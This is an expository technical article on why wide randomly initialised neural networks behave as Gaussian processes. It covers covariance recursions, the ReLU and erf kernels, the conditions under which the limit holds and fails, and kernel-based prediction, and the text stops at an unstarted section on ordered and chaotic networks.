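# Wide random neural networks as Gaussian processes, and their response to small input changes before and after training

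## What a random network, a representation and a Gaussian process are

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters that passes an input vector through a sequence of layers. Training adjusts the parameters to fit data, nearly always starting from random values. An untrained network is therefore a random function, and drawing new parameter values gives a different function. In 1994 Radford Neal found that, for a network with one hidden layer, this random function approaches a Gaussian process (a random function with especially simple statistics) as the layer becomes wide. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to networks with many layers.

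The result is useful because it lets one calculate, without running any network, how similar a wide random network's responses to two inputs will be. When the inputs are nearly identical, the same calculation gives the network's sensitivity to a small input change.

### The layer equation

In a fully connected network, every neuron in a layer receives the values of all the neurons in the layer before it. Write $x^0$ for the input, a vector with $d$ components, and $N_l$ for the width of layer $l$, meaning its number of neurons (so $N_0 = d$). The depth $L$ is the number of layers. Layer $l$ computes

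$$z_i^l = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{l-1}} W_{ij}^l\, x_j^{l-1} + b_i^l, \qquad x_i^l = \phi(z_i^l).$$

The pre-activation $z_i^l$ of neuron $i$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a bias. The activation function $\phi$ then acts on each neuron separately. Two common choices are tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The whole vector $x^l$ is the layer's representation of the input. The last layer usually leaves out $\phi$, so its pre-activations are the network's output.

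Initialisation is the random draw of all these parameters before training. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N_{l-1}$, and each bias from one with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. A layer of 1,000 neurons fed by another 1,000 has a million weights, but for given layer widths, the two numbers $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ determine the distribution of all the weights and biases. Most papers write $\sigma_w^2$, but notation varies, and Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), for instance, write $g$ in *Lecture notes*.

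Why divide by the width? Hold the previous layer's values fixed and look at a single pre-activation. It is a sum of independent terms with mean zero, and the variances of independent terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_i^l) = \sigma_w^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N_{l-1}}\sum_j (x_j^{l-1})^2 + \sigma_b^2.$$

The weights thus contribute $\sigma_w^2$ times the average squared neuron value, which does not grow with the width of the layer. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and an average squared value of 0.5, the contribution is 1 at both width 100 and width 10,000. If every weight had variance 2 regardless of width, the contributions at those widths would be 100 and 10,000. Typical pre-activations would then be around 10 and 100, and tanh would return almost exactly −1 or 1 for most neurons. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that the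 scaling keeps the input to each neuron of order one at any width. Some authors instead draw the weights with a variance of order one and multiply the sum by $1/\sqrt{N}$, which gives the same network at initialisation.

### Randomness over weights and randomness over inputs

In the theory of random networks, "random" nearly always means that we fix the inputs and redraw the weights many times. The word can also refer to fixing the weights and varying the inputs, as we do when we measure a network's accuracy on a test set.

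Confusing correlation across inputs with correlation across random draws of the weights leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose every input in a data set is a multiple $cv$ of one vector $v$, and the biases are zero. Across this data set, the pre-activations of any two first-layer neurons in one network are perfectly correlated or anti-correlated, because both are proportional to $c$. But for a single fixed input, the same two pre-activations are independent across random draws of the weights, because each neuron's weights are drawn independently.

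Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, a course for physicists, argues that the collection of all possible draws, the ensemble, is the right thing to study, because nothing singles out one draw over another. But anyone who trains a network has one draw, and it is fair to ask what an average over networks nobody built has to do with it. The answer lies in the width. Every neuron in a layer has its own independent set of weights, so a layer of 1,000 neurons already contains something close to 1,000 draws. Poole and colleagues accordingly describe two inputs $x^1$ and $x^2$ by averages over the neurons of one fixed network,

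$$q_{ab}^l = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} z_i^l(x^a)\, z_i^l(x^b), \qquad a, b \in \{1, 2\},$$

and in their simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, single networks stay close to the ensemble prediction.

### Covariance, correlation and the Gaussian process

For one neuron and two fixed inputs $x$ and $x'$, each draw of the weights gives a pair of numbers, $z(x)$ and $z(x')$. Both have mean zero over draws, so their covariance is the average of their product, $\mathbb{E}[z(x)z(x')]$. The variance of $z(x)$ is its covariance with itself. The correlation $c$ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so it lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on overall scale.

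For a first-layer neuron the covariance takes one line of algebra. Multiply out the product of the two sums. Every term that pairs two different weights averages to zero, and what remains is the formula with which Lee and colleagues start their calculation:

$$K(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \frac{x \cdot x'}{d}.$$

Suppose both inputs have components with an average square of 1, so that $x\cdot x/d = 1$, and suppose $x \cdot x'/d = 0.9$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1.5$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$, the variances and the covariance fill a 2 × 2 matrix:

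$$\begin{pmatrix} K(x,x) & K(x,x') \\ K(x',x) & K(x',x') \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.60 & 1.45 \\ 1.45 & 1.60 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlation is 1.45/1.60, or about 0.906. It is slightly above 0.9 because both inputs receive the same bias, which makes the responses more alike.

Two function values with a correlation of 0.9 can still differ noticeably. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a case with both variances equal to 1. If the function's value at one input is 1.2, its value at the other has mean 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is 0.64 to 1.52. Raising the correlation to 0.95 reduces the standard deviation only to 0.31. In general, when both variances are 1 and the correlation is $c$, the average squared difference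 between the two values is $2(1-c)$. The decorrelation, $1 - c$, is therefore the quantity to watch for similar inputs.

All this extends from two inputs to any number. In the *Regression* chapter of their textbook, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables in which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the values of a random function, one for each possible input. Jointly Gaussian means that every weighted sum of the values has a Gaussian distribution, which is a stronger condition than each value being Gaussian. The process is fully specified by the mean at each input, which is always zero for these networks, and the covariance for each pair of inputs, which is given by a function called the kernel. Adding a third input doesn't change the joint distribution of the values at the first two, so we can analyze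 any pair of inputs using only their 2 × 2 covariance matrix.

The simplest example, from the lecture slides *Gaussian Processes* (Wilson, 2026), is the random line $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$, with $w_0$ and $w_1$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution over parameters gives a distribution over functions. Its kernel is $1 + xx'$, so the values at $x = 1$ and $x' = 2$ have variances 2 and 5, covariance 3 and correlation 0.95.

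A first-layer neuron in a network is such a case with more parameters. For fixed inputs, its pre-activation is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so it is exactly a Gaussian process at any width. Deeper neurons receive random values that have passed through $\phi$, so their pre-activations are Gaussian processes only in the limit of wide layers, where the central limit theorem applies. The covariance between an infinitely wide random network's outputs at two inputs is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel.

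### What the kernel says about wiggliness

To see what functions a kernel produces, choose a fine grid of points on a line, fill in the covariance matrix for all pairs of them, draw one Gaussian vector with that matrix, and plot it. A standard kernel for practice is the squared exponential,

$$k(r) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $r$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ is the length-scale, roughly how far one must move before the function can change much. Dive into Deep Learning plots samples on an interval of length 25 for length-scales from 0.1 to 10, and they go from frantic to nearly straight. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, a later chapter of the same textbook, give a count to go with the picture: on average, a sampled function crosses zero going upwards $1/(2\pi\ell)$ times per unit of length. For that interval the numbers come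 out as follows.

| Length-scale $\ell$ | Correlation at distance 1 | Expected upward zero crossings over length 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 39.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.4 |

With the narrow kernel, the function's values at two points a distance 1 apart are almost uncorrelated, and the function can rise and fall about forty times. With the broad kernel, the two values are nearly equal, and most samples never complete an oscillation. The correlation falls gradually with distance, from 0.61 at one length-scale $\ell$ to 0.14 at $2\ell$ and 0.01 at $3\ell$.

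How much a function changes when its input moves slightly depends on the kernel's shape near zero distance as well as its width. With $\ell = 1$, the squared exponential and the exponential kernel $\exp(-r/\ell)$ look similar at distance 1, where their values are 0.61 and 0.37. But at zero distance the squared exponential is flat, while the exponential comes to a point. When the input moves by 0.01, the decorrelation is 0.00005 for the squared exponential and about 0.01 for the exponential. The function's value therefore typically changes by 1% of its standard deviation with the squared exponential and 14% with the exponential. Functions from the exponential kernel are continuous but have no slope anywhere. Rasmussen and Williams add that if such a function touches zero at some point, it almost surely has infinitely many zeros in any small interval starting there.

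A neural network's kernel is determined by its activation function and initial variances rather than picked by hand. Halverson gives an example with one hidden layer, cosine activations and random phases for biases, in which the kernel is exactly a squared exponential with length-scale $\sqrt{d/\sigma_w^2}$, where $\sigma_w^2$ refers to the first layer's weights. Quadrupling the weight variance halves the length-scale. Rasmussen and Williams show the same tendency for a hidden layer of error functions, which are S-shaped curves much like tanh. As the scale of the input weights goes from 1 to 3 to 10, the sampled functions vary faster. These functions also level off far from the origin, where all the S-curves have flattened out, so their kernel depends on the positions of the two inputs as well as the distance between them.

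### From the angle between inputs to their correlation

In the first-layer formula the two inputs enter through their inner product $x \cdot x'$. For inputs of equal length, that makes the angle $\theta$ between them the natural measure of how different they are. If the biases are zero, the correlation of the first-layer pre-activations is exactly $\cos\theta$, and for small angles in radians

$$1 - c = 1 - \cos\theta \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2}.$$

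An image of 784 pixels whose values have an average square of 1 is a vector of length $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, adds a vector of length 0.28, or 1% of the image's length. This change is almost perpendicular to the image, as a random direction in 784 dimensions nearly always is, so the angle between the original and changed images is about 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. The decorrelation $1 - c$ is about half the square of this angle, or 0.00005. With the variances used earlier ($\sigma_w^2 = 1.5$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$), the shared biases reduce it to about 0.000047. Halving the angle divides the decorrelation by four. Brightening the image by multiplying every pixel by 1.01 would change its length but leave the angle at zero.

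The link between angle and correlation also holds inside the network. The correlation that Poole and colleagues compute, $c = q_{12}/\sqrt{q_{11}q_{22}}$, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of pre-activations in a layer. If the biases are zero, the cosine of the angle between two representations equals the correlation between the pre-activations they produce in the next layer, taken over draws of that layer's weights. We can therefore follow a pair of inputs through the layers with a single number. To get a one-dimensional picture, Poole and colleagues send in a circle of inputs and plot the correlation at each layer against the angle between two points on the circle. At the start the curve is $\cos\theta$, a very broad kernel. Whether it stays broad depends on the variances and the depth.

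"Smoothness" here means how little a representation or an output changes when the input changes slightly. The measure of change must be stated because the result can depend on it. For example, multiplying the output by ten makes every difference ten times larger but leaves every correlation unchanged. For two representations of equal length with correlation $c$, the distance between them as a fraction of that length is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. The slightly altered image starts at a relative distance of 0.01 from the original. If the correlation falls to 0.5 in some deep layer, the relative distance has grown to 1.

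The practical question is how far apart a given architecture, activation function and pair of initial variances place the representations of two nearly identical inputs, and whether training changes that distance. Too little separation is a problem, as is too much. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) found in *Deep Information Propagation* that a deep network trains only if information about its inputs can get through the random layers, and a network that maps all inputs to almost the same representation has lost that information. Halverson describes a limit of very wide networks, known as lazy training, in which the hidden representations barely change from their values at initialisation. In that limit, an answer for random weights would nearly answer the question for trained networks too. Helias and colleagues point out that representations in the Gaussian process limit do not depend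 on what the network is learning to predict, and they consider learning task-dependent representations central to why neural networks perform as well as they do.

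## Deriving the Gaussian process limit and computing its covariance

The first layer of a random network is a Gaussian process at any width. For deeper layers we need two standard results. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian. By the law of large numbers, an average of many independent terms is close to its expected value.

### One hidden layer

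Take a network with a single hidden layer of width $N$. Its output neuron $i$ computes

$$z_i^2(x) = b_i^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^2\, \phi(z_j^1(x)).$$

In Neal's argument, each hidden neuron $j$ contributes one term to the sum, its value times its outgoing weight. Different hidden neurons have different weights and biases, so for a fixed input the terms are independent. They also have the same distribution, with mean zero and variance proportional to $1/N$. As $N$ grows, the sum has more terms, each of them smaller, and it becomes Gaussian as long as $\phi(z_j^1)$ has finite variance.

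A Gaussian process also requires the values at different inputs to be jointly Gaussian. For two inputs, hidden neuron $j$ contributes the pair $W_{ij}^2\phi(z_j^1(x))$ and $W_{ij}^2\phi(z_j^1(x'))$. The central limit theorem for vectors applies because these pairs are independent across $j$, even though the two numbers within each pair depend on each other. The same argument holds for any finite number of inputs. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) present the argument this way in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*.

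The same algebra as for the first layer gives the covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i^2(x)\,z_i^2(x')] = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z_1^1(x))\,\phi(z_1^1(x'))\big].$$

Halverson points out that the covariance equals that of the limit exactly at every width, whereas the output distribution approaches a Gaussian only as the hidden layer widens. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, each hidden neuron has an even chance of returning zero for a given non-zero input. The output of a network of width $N$ is therefore exactly zero with probability $2^{-N}$, which is half of all draws at width 1 and about 0.1% at width 10. A Gaussian variable with positive variance has no chance of being exactly zero, so these narrow networks are not Gaussian.

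### Why neurons in the same layer become independent

To add another layer, we have to sum over the neurons $z_1^2, z_2^2, \dots$, and the central limit theorem requires those to be independent. They have separate incoming weights, but they all take the same hidden layer as input. Hanin (2023), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, notes that Neal's thesis mistakenly infers that the neurons are independent because their weights are, which is false at finite width.

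To see what connects them, hold the hidden layer fixed and redraw only the weights that leave it. With Gaussian weights, the neurons in the next layer are then independent Gaussian variables, and they all have the same covariance across the two inputs:

$$\hat K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(z_j^1(x))\,\phi(z_j^1(x')).$$

This empirical covariance is an average over the hidden neurons, so it changes when we redraw the hidden layer. In a draw where $\hat K(x,x)$ is large, all the neurons in the next layer tend to have large magnitudes, so they are not independent, even though they are uncorrelated.

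By the law of large numbers, the dependence between next-layer neurons disappears as the width $N$ grows. For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, no biases, and hidden pre-activations of variance 1, $\hat K(x,x)$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5/N}$, which is 0.71 at width 10, 0.22 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 10,000. The correlation between the squares of two next-layer neurons is $5/(2N+15)$, which falls from 0.14 at width 10 to 0.0025 at width 1,000. In the limit, $\hat K$ is the same in every draw, so the neurons no longer share any source of randomness.

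### More than one hidden layer

Lee and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks by taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time. Once the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the neurons in the second are independent Gaussian processes. The one-layer argument then applies to each later layer in turn, up to the output.

They also give a derivation that doesn't depend on the order of the limits. If the weights are Gaussian, a layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian given the previous layer's empirical covariance matrix, even at finite width. A finite network is thus a mixture of Gaussians, and each layer's distribution depends on the previous layer only through this random matrix. The matrix's variance shrinks as $1/N$, so in the limit each layer's matrix becomes a fixed function of the previous one.

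Taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time doesn't describe a real network well, since its layers are all, say, 1,000 neurons wide. At finite width, the values entering the third layer are only approximately Gaussian, and Matthews and colleagues warn that the speed at which they approach the limit could affect the distribution in later layers. They prove that, with Gaussian weights, the output still converges to the same Gaussian process when all the widths grow together, whether at equal or very different rates.

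Matthews and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of function values becomes Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. They write this weighted sum as a sum over the neurons of the last hidden layer. The terms are dependent but exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the neurons leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A central limit theorem from 1958 applies to exchangeable terms under three conditions: the terms are uncorrelated, the squares of any two become uncorrelated in the limit, and the third absolute moment grows more slowly than the square root of the width. They check these conditions layer by layer.

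Hanin allows more general weights. They can have any distribution with the right mean and variance whose higher moments are finite. For example, each weight could be set by a coin flip to $+\sigma_w/\sqrt N$ or $-\sigma_w/\sqrt N$. The limit is the same as for Gaussian weights, apart from the effects of the first layer's weights. The number of input components stays fixed, so a first-layer pre-activation with non-Gaussian weights need not be Gaussian. If an input has a single non-zero component and there are no biases, coin-flip weights give each first-layer pre-activation just two possible values. The deeper layers still become Gaussian processes, but their covariance depends on the distribution of the first layer's weights.

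Hanin's result is also stronger in that the networks converge as continuous functions on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem of Matthews and colleagues covers a countable list of inputs, and they note that it leaves out properties such as continuity, which involve uncountably many inputs at once. Hanin's proof has an extra step, which shows that, with high probability, the distance between two outputs is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, where the constant does not grow with the width. The stronger form of convergence matters for small input changes because it covers the largest value that a random network takes over all points near an image, which depends on infinitely many inputs.

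### Conditions to check

Before using the limit for a particular fully connected network, one should check the following.

- Every hidden layer is wide, and the depth is fixed while the widths grow.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to the width of the layer feeding them. Finite variance is not quite enough for the deep theorems, which also assume that higher moments are finite.
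- The weights are independent, or any dependence among them becomes negligible in large sums.
- The biases are Gaussian. Each neuron has one bias, so nothing averages out its distribution. A neuron with a coin-flip bias is a Gaussian variable plus a coin flip at any width.
- The activation function does not grow too fast. Matthews and colleagues require $|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$, which holds for ReLU and tanh. Hanin requires only that the slope of $\phi$ grows no faster than some power of $u$, so $\phi(u) = u^3$ is also allowed.
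- The output weights are independent of all the hidden parameters. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, relies on this condition to extend the limit to many other architectures.

### How the limit fails

A single narrow layer is enough to prevent the network from converging to a Gaussian process. Suppose one hidden ReLU layer has five neurons and all the others are infinitely wide, with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases. The average over the five neurons stays random, however wide the other layers are. For an input whose pre-activations have variance 1, the variance passed to the later layers has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With probability 1/32, all five neurons output zero, and so does the network. The output's average fourth power is 6, twice that of a Gaussian variable with the same variance. According to Matthews and colleagues, deep Gaussian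 processes, which feed one Gaussian process into another, are not close to Gaussian processes for the same reason, since their intermediate layers are typically narrow.

Heavy-tailed weights also break the Gaussian limit. The Cauchy distribution has infinite variance, and the average of any number of independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw. A few enormous terms dominate the sum, so adding more terms doesn't make it Gaussian. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023), in *Beyond iid weights*, study which weight distributions preserve the limit. They drew 10,000 random seven-layer tanh networks for each of several distributions, and with Cauchy weights the pre-activations matched the Gaussian prediction poorly. Neal had already studied networks whose weights have infinite variance. With one hidden layer and suitable scaling, these networks converge to alpha-stable processes,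 which keep the heavy tails.

Strong correlation between weights is the remaining way the limit can fail. In the extreme case, all the weights entering a neuron are copies of one random number with variance $2/N$. The sum is then that number times the sum of the previous layer's values, which can't cancel because ReLU values are never negative. If the previous pre-activations are independent with variance 1, the new variance is $1 + 0.318(N-1)$, which grows without bound as $N$ increases. At width 1,000 it is about 319, whereas independent weights give 1.

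Nait Saada and colleagues prove that the limit still holds under milder dependence between weights, provided that shuffling the rows or columns of the weight matrix leaves its distribution unchanged, the entries are uncorrelated, and certain higher moments behave nearly as they would for independent weights. Random orthogonal matrices meet these conditions, as do suitably shuffled matrices in which most blocks are zero. Low-rank matrices also meet them if the rank grows in proportion to the width. A matrix of fixed rank would act as a narrow layer, because it would pass every representation through a fixed number of dimensions. In simulations with these weight distributions, Nait Saada and colleagues found excellent agreement with the Gaussian prediction already at width 30.

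Which weights are correlated also matters. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021), in *Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, correlate the weights within each filter, a small block of weights that a convolutional network applies all over an image. The filters remain independent of each other, and the central limit theorem applies to a sum over filters, so the limit is still a Gaussian process, but with a different covariance.

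### The covariance recursion

When the conditions hold, we can compute the covariance one layer at a time. Write $K^l(x,x')$ for the covariance of a layer-$l$ pre-activation at two inputs. The first layer has $K^1(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x\cdot x'/d$, and after that

$$K^{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z_1)\phi(z_2)\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^l(x,x)$ and $K^l(x',x')$, and covariance $K^l(x,x')$. The expectation therefore depends on just three numbers from the previous layer. Everything else about the inputs has dropped out. Setting $x' = x$ gives the recursion for the variance, and at the last layer $K^L$ is the NNGP kernel.

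Poole and colleagues use the same recursion to analyze how signals travel through random networks. That line of work treats the pre-activations as Gaussian as an approximation, whereas Matthews and colleagues stress that this needs to be proved from the growing width.

The recursion can always be computed numerically, since the expectation is a two-dimensional integral. This integral has no simple closed form for tanh, so Lee and colleagues compute it once for a grid of variances and correlations and store the results in a table. They rescale all inputs to the same length, so that every input has the same variance at a given layer. Each layer then requires one table lookup per pair of inputs.

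### The arc-cosine kernel for ReLU

For ReLU we can do the integral by hand. We start with the case where $z_1$ and $z_2$ have variance 1 and correlation $c = \cos\theta$. We can generate such a pair by drawing a point in the plane from a standard Gaussian and projecting it onto two unit vectors at angle $\theta$. If the point has distance $r$ from the origin and direction $\alpha$ relative to the first vector, then $z_1 = r\cos\alpha$ and $z_2 = r\cos(\alpha - \theta)$.

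The product $\phi(z_1)\phi(z_2)$ is non-zero only when both projections are positive, which happens for directions between $\theta - \pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The distance and the direction are independent, every direction is equally likely, and $r^2$ has mean 2. So

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_1)\phi(z_2)] = \frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-\theta)\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

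ReLU also has the property that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For other variances we therefore just multiply by the two standard deviations:

$$K^{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{K^l(x,x)\,K^l(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle whose cosine is the correlation at layer $l$. This is the arc-cosine kernel, which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published in 2009. According to Matthews and colleagues, they reached the correct recursion through an invalid argument, one that fed a feature map's output back into the same map although the dimensions need not match.

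The two inputs from the previous section give an example with biases, using $\sigma_w^2 = 1.5$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$. Their first-layer variances were both 1.60 and their covariance was 1.45. One ReLU layer gives variances of $0.1 + 1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.30$ and a covariance of 1.198, so the correlation rises from 0.906 to 0.921.

The choice $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ without biases is especially simple, because ReLU halves the average square of a Gaussian variable and the weight variance doubles it again. The variance then stays the same from layer to layer, and the correlation follows

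$$c' = \frac{1}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big), \qquad \theta = \arccos c.$$

This is a correlation map, a function that takes the correlation of two inputs' pre-activations at one layer to their correlation at the next. For two orthogonal inputs, the first-layer pre-activations have correlation 0, so $\theta = \pi/2$ and the formula gives a correlation of $1/\pi \approx 0.318$ at the second layer. The correlation rises to 0.494 at the third layer and 0.605 at the fourth. Over these three steps, the angle between the two vectors of pre-activations falls from 90° to about 53°.

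Unrelated inputs become correlated even without a shared bias because ReLU values are never negative and so have a positive mean. For a standard Gaussian input, this mean is 0.399. Two independent ReLU values then have an average product of $0.399^2 = 0.159$, compared with an average square of 0.5, a ratio of 0.318. All representations share this positive component, so they point in more similar directions.

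### The arcsine kernel for erf

The kernel for the error function, erf, also has a closed form, which Christopher Williams derived in 1997. A short way to find it is to write erf as the average of a random sign,

$$\mathrm{erf}(z) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\mathrm{sign}(z + \xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 1/2. With independent noise for each input, the average product of two erf values equals the average product of the signs of $z_1 + \xi_1$ and $z_2 + \xi_2$. The noise raises each variance by 1/2 and leaves the covariance alone, so these two variables have correlation

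$$\rho = \frac{2K^l(x,x')}{\sqrt{\big(1+2K^l(x,x)\big)\big(1+2K^l(x',x')\big)}}.$$

The picture of a random point in the plane now gives the rest. If the correlation is $\rho = \cos\theta$, the two projections have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the average product of the signs is $1 - 2\theta/\pi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. Hence

$$K^{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho.$$

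The correlation map for erf depends on the variance because erf, unlike ReLU, behaves differently at different scales. If both variances are 1 and there are no biases, the map is $c' = \arcsin(2c/3)/\arcsin(2/3)$. A weight variance of about 2.15 keeps the variance at 1. The table compares this map with the ReLU map.

| Correlation $c$ | Next layer, ReLU | Next layer, erf at variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
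| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.109 | −0.466 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.466 |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

ReLU raises every correlation below 1. It raises even a correlation of −1 to 0, because no neuron is active for both inputs. At this variance, erf instead moves correlations towards 0, except −1 and 1, which it leaves unchanged. The next section covers what happens when many layers repeat this map.

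### The correlation map as a power series

There is also a formula that works for any activation function and shows what shapes the correlation map can have. It uses the Hermite polynomials, which play the same role for Gaussian variables as sines and cosines do for periodic functions. In normalised form they begin

$$h_0(z) = 1, \quad h_1(z) = z, \quad h_2(z) = \frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt 2}, \quad h_3(z) = \frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt 6}.$$

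Suppose that both inputs have variance $q$ at some layer. We can write the activation function as a sum of these polynomials,

$$\phi(\sqrt q\, z) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} a_n h_n(z), \qquad a_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt q\, z)\,h_n(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. The expansion is useful because of the following fact about two standard Gaussian variables $u$ and $v$ with correlation $c$:

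$$\mathbb{E}[h_m(u)h_n(v)] = \begin{cases} c^n & \text{if } m = n, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To prove this, we multiply the generating function $e^{tu - t^2/2} = \sum_n h_n(u)\,t^n/\sqrt{n!}$ by the same expression in $s$ and $v$ and take the average. The left side becomes $e^{cts} = \sum_n c^n t^n s^n/n!$, which contains only equal powers of $t$ and $s$. Matching coefficients on both sides gives the result.

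Now substitute the expansion of $\phi$ into the covariance recursion. All the mixed terms vanish and $\mathbb{E}[\phi(\sqrt q\, u)\phi(\sqrt q\, v)] = \sum_n a_n^2 c^n$. Dividing the new covariance by the new variance gives the correlation map

$$c' = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_n a_n^2 c^n}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_n a_n^2} = \sum_{n=0}^\infty p_n c^n.$$

The coefficients $p_n$ contain squares, so none of them is negative, and they add up to 1. For the two examples above,

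$$\text{ReLU:}\quad c' = 0.318 + 0.5\,c + 0.159\,c^2 + 0.013\,c^4 + \dots$$
$$\text{erf:}\quad c' = 0.914\,c + 0.068\,c^3 + 0.014\,c^5 + \dots$$

The constant term comes from the biases and the mean of the activation function, which are the same for all inputs. An odd activation function such as erf or tanh has mean zero and its series has only odd powers, so without biases orthogonal inputs stay orthogonal. Between $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, every such series is increasing and convex, unless the activation function is constant or linear. Therefore, if one pair of inputs in this range has a higher correlation than another at one layer, it also has a higher correlation at the next. Amit Daniely and colleagues called this function the "dual activation" in 2016.

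### Prediction with the kernel

The kernel describes a network before it has seen any data. In Bayesian statistics, such a description is called a prior, which is a distribution over possible functions that we update using observations. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes each random network as a sample from this prior. The Bayesian update takes only linear algebra for a Gaussian process, while for an ordinary network it is a very hard calculation over all the weights.

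Suppose that we have $n$ training inputs with target values $t$, and that each target equals the true function value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs. The prediction at $x_*$ is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}\, t, \qquad \text{variance} = K(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

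With a single training input, no noise and all variances equal to 1, the prediction at a new input is the training target times the prior correlation between the outputs at the two inputs. Suppose the target is 1, the two inputs are orthogonal, and the network is a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases. With one hidden layer, the correlation and the prediction are both 0.318, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.95. With three hidden layers, they are both 0.605, and the standard deviation is 0.80. The training example has more influence on the deeper network's prediction, even though the data are the same, because the deeper network's prior gives the two outputs a higher correlation.

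Lee and colleagues tested such predictions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They treated the category labels as numerical targets and chose the depth and initial variances on separate validation images. With 50,000 MNIST training images, the best Gaussian process classified 98.79% of test images correctly, compared with 98.64% for the best fully connected network trained by gradient descent. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the figures were 55.66% and 53.13%. Test images with a higher predicted variance also had larger errors on average.

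This comparison used gradient descent, which is not Bayesian updating, so it doesn't test whether a finite network gives the same answers as the limit when both follow Bayes' rule. Matthews and colleagues ran that test on six small problems, using networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons and a slow but accurate method for sampling the weights. The finite network and the Gaussian process agreed closely on five of the six. On one of those five, which had 100 data points, the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds.

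The exception was a data set on the water resistance of yacht hulls, where the finite network made significantly better predictions than the Gaussian process. It had six input variables, more than any of the other problems, and the computation required kept Matthews and colleagues from trying wider networks or larger data sets. The two models agreed on five problems, but these had at most 100 training points and two input dimensions, or four in one case, so they are weak evidence about image-sized inputs. Matthews and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating from these results.

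## Finding whether a network is ordered or chaotic

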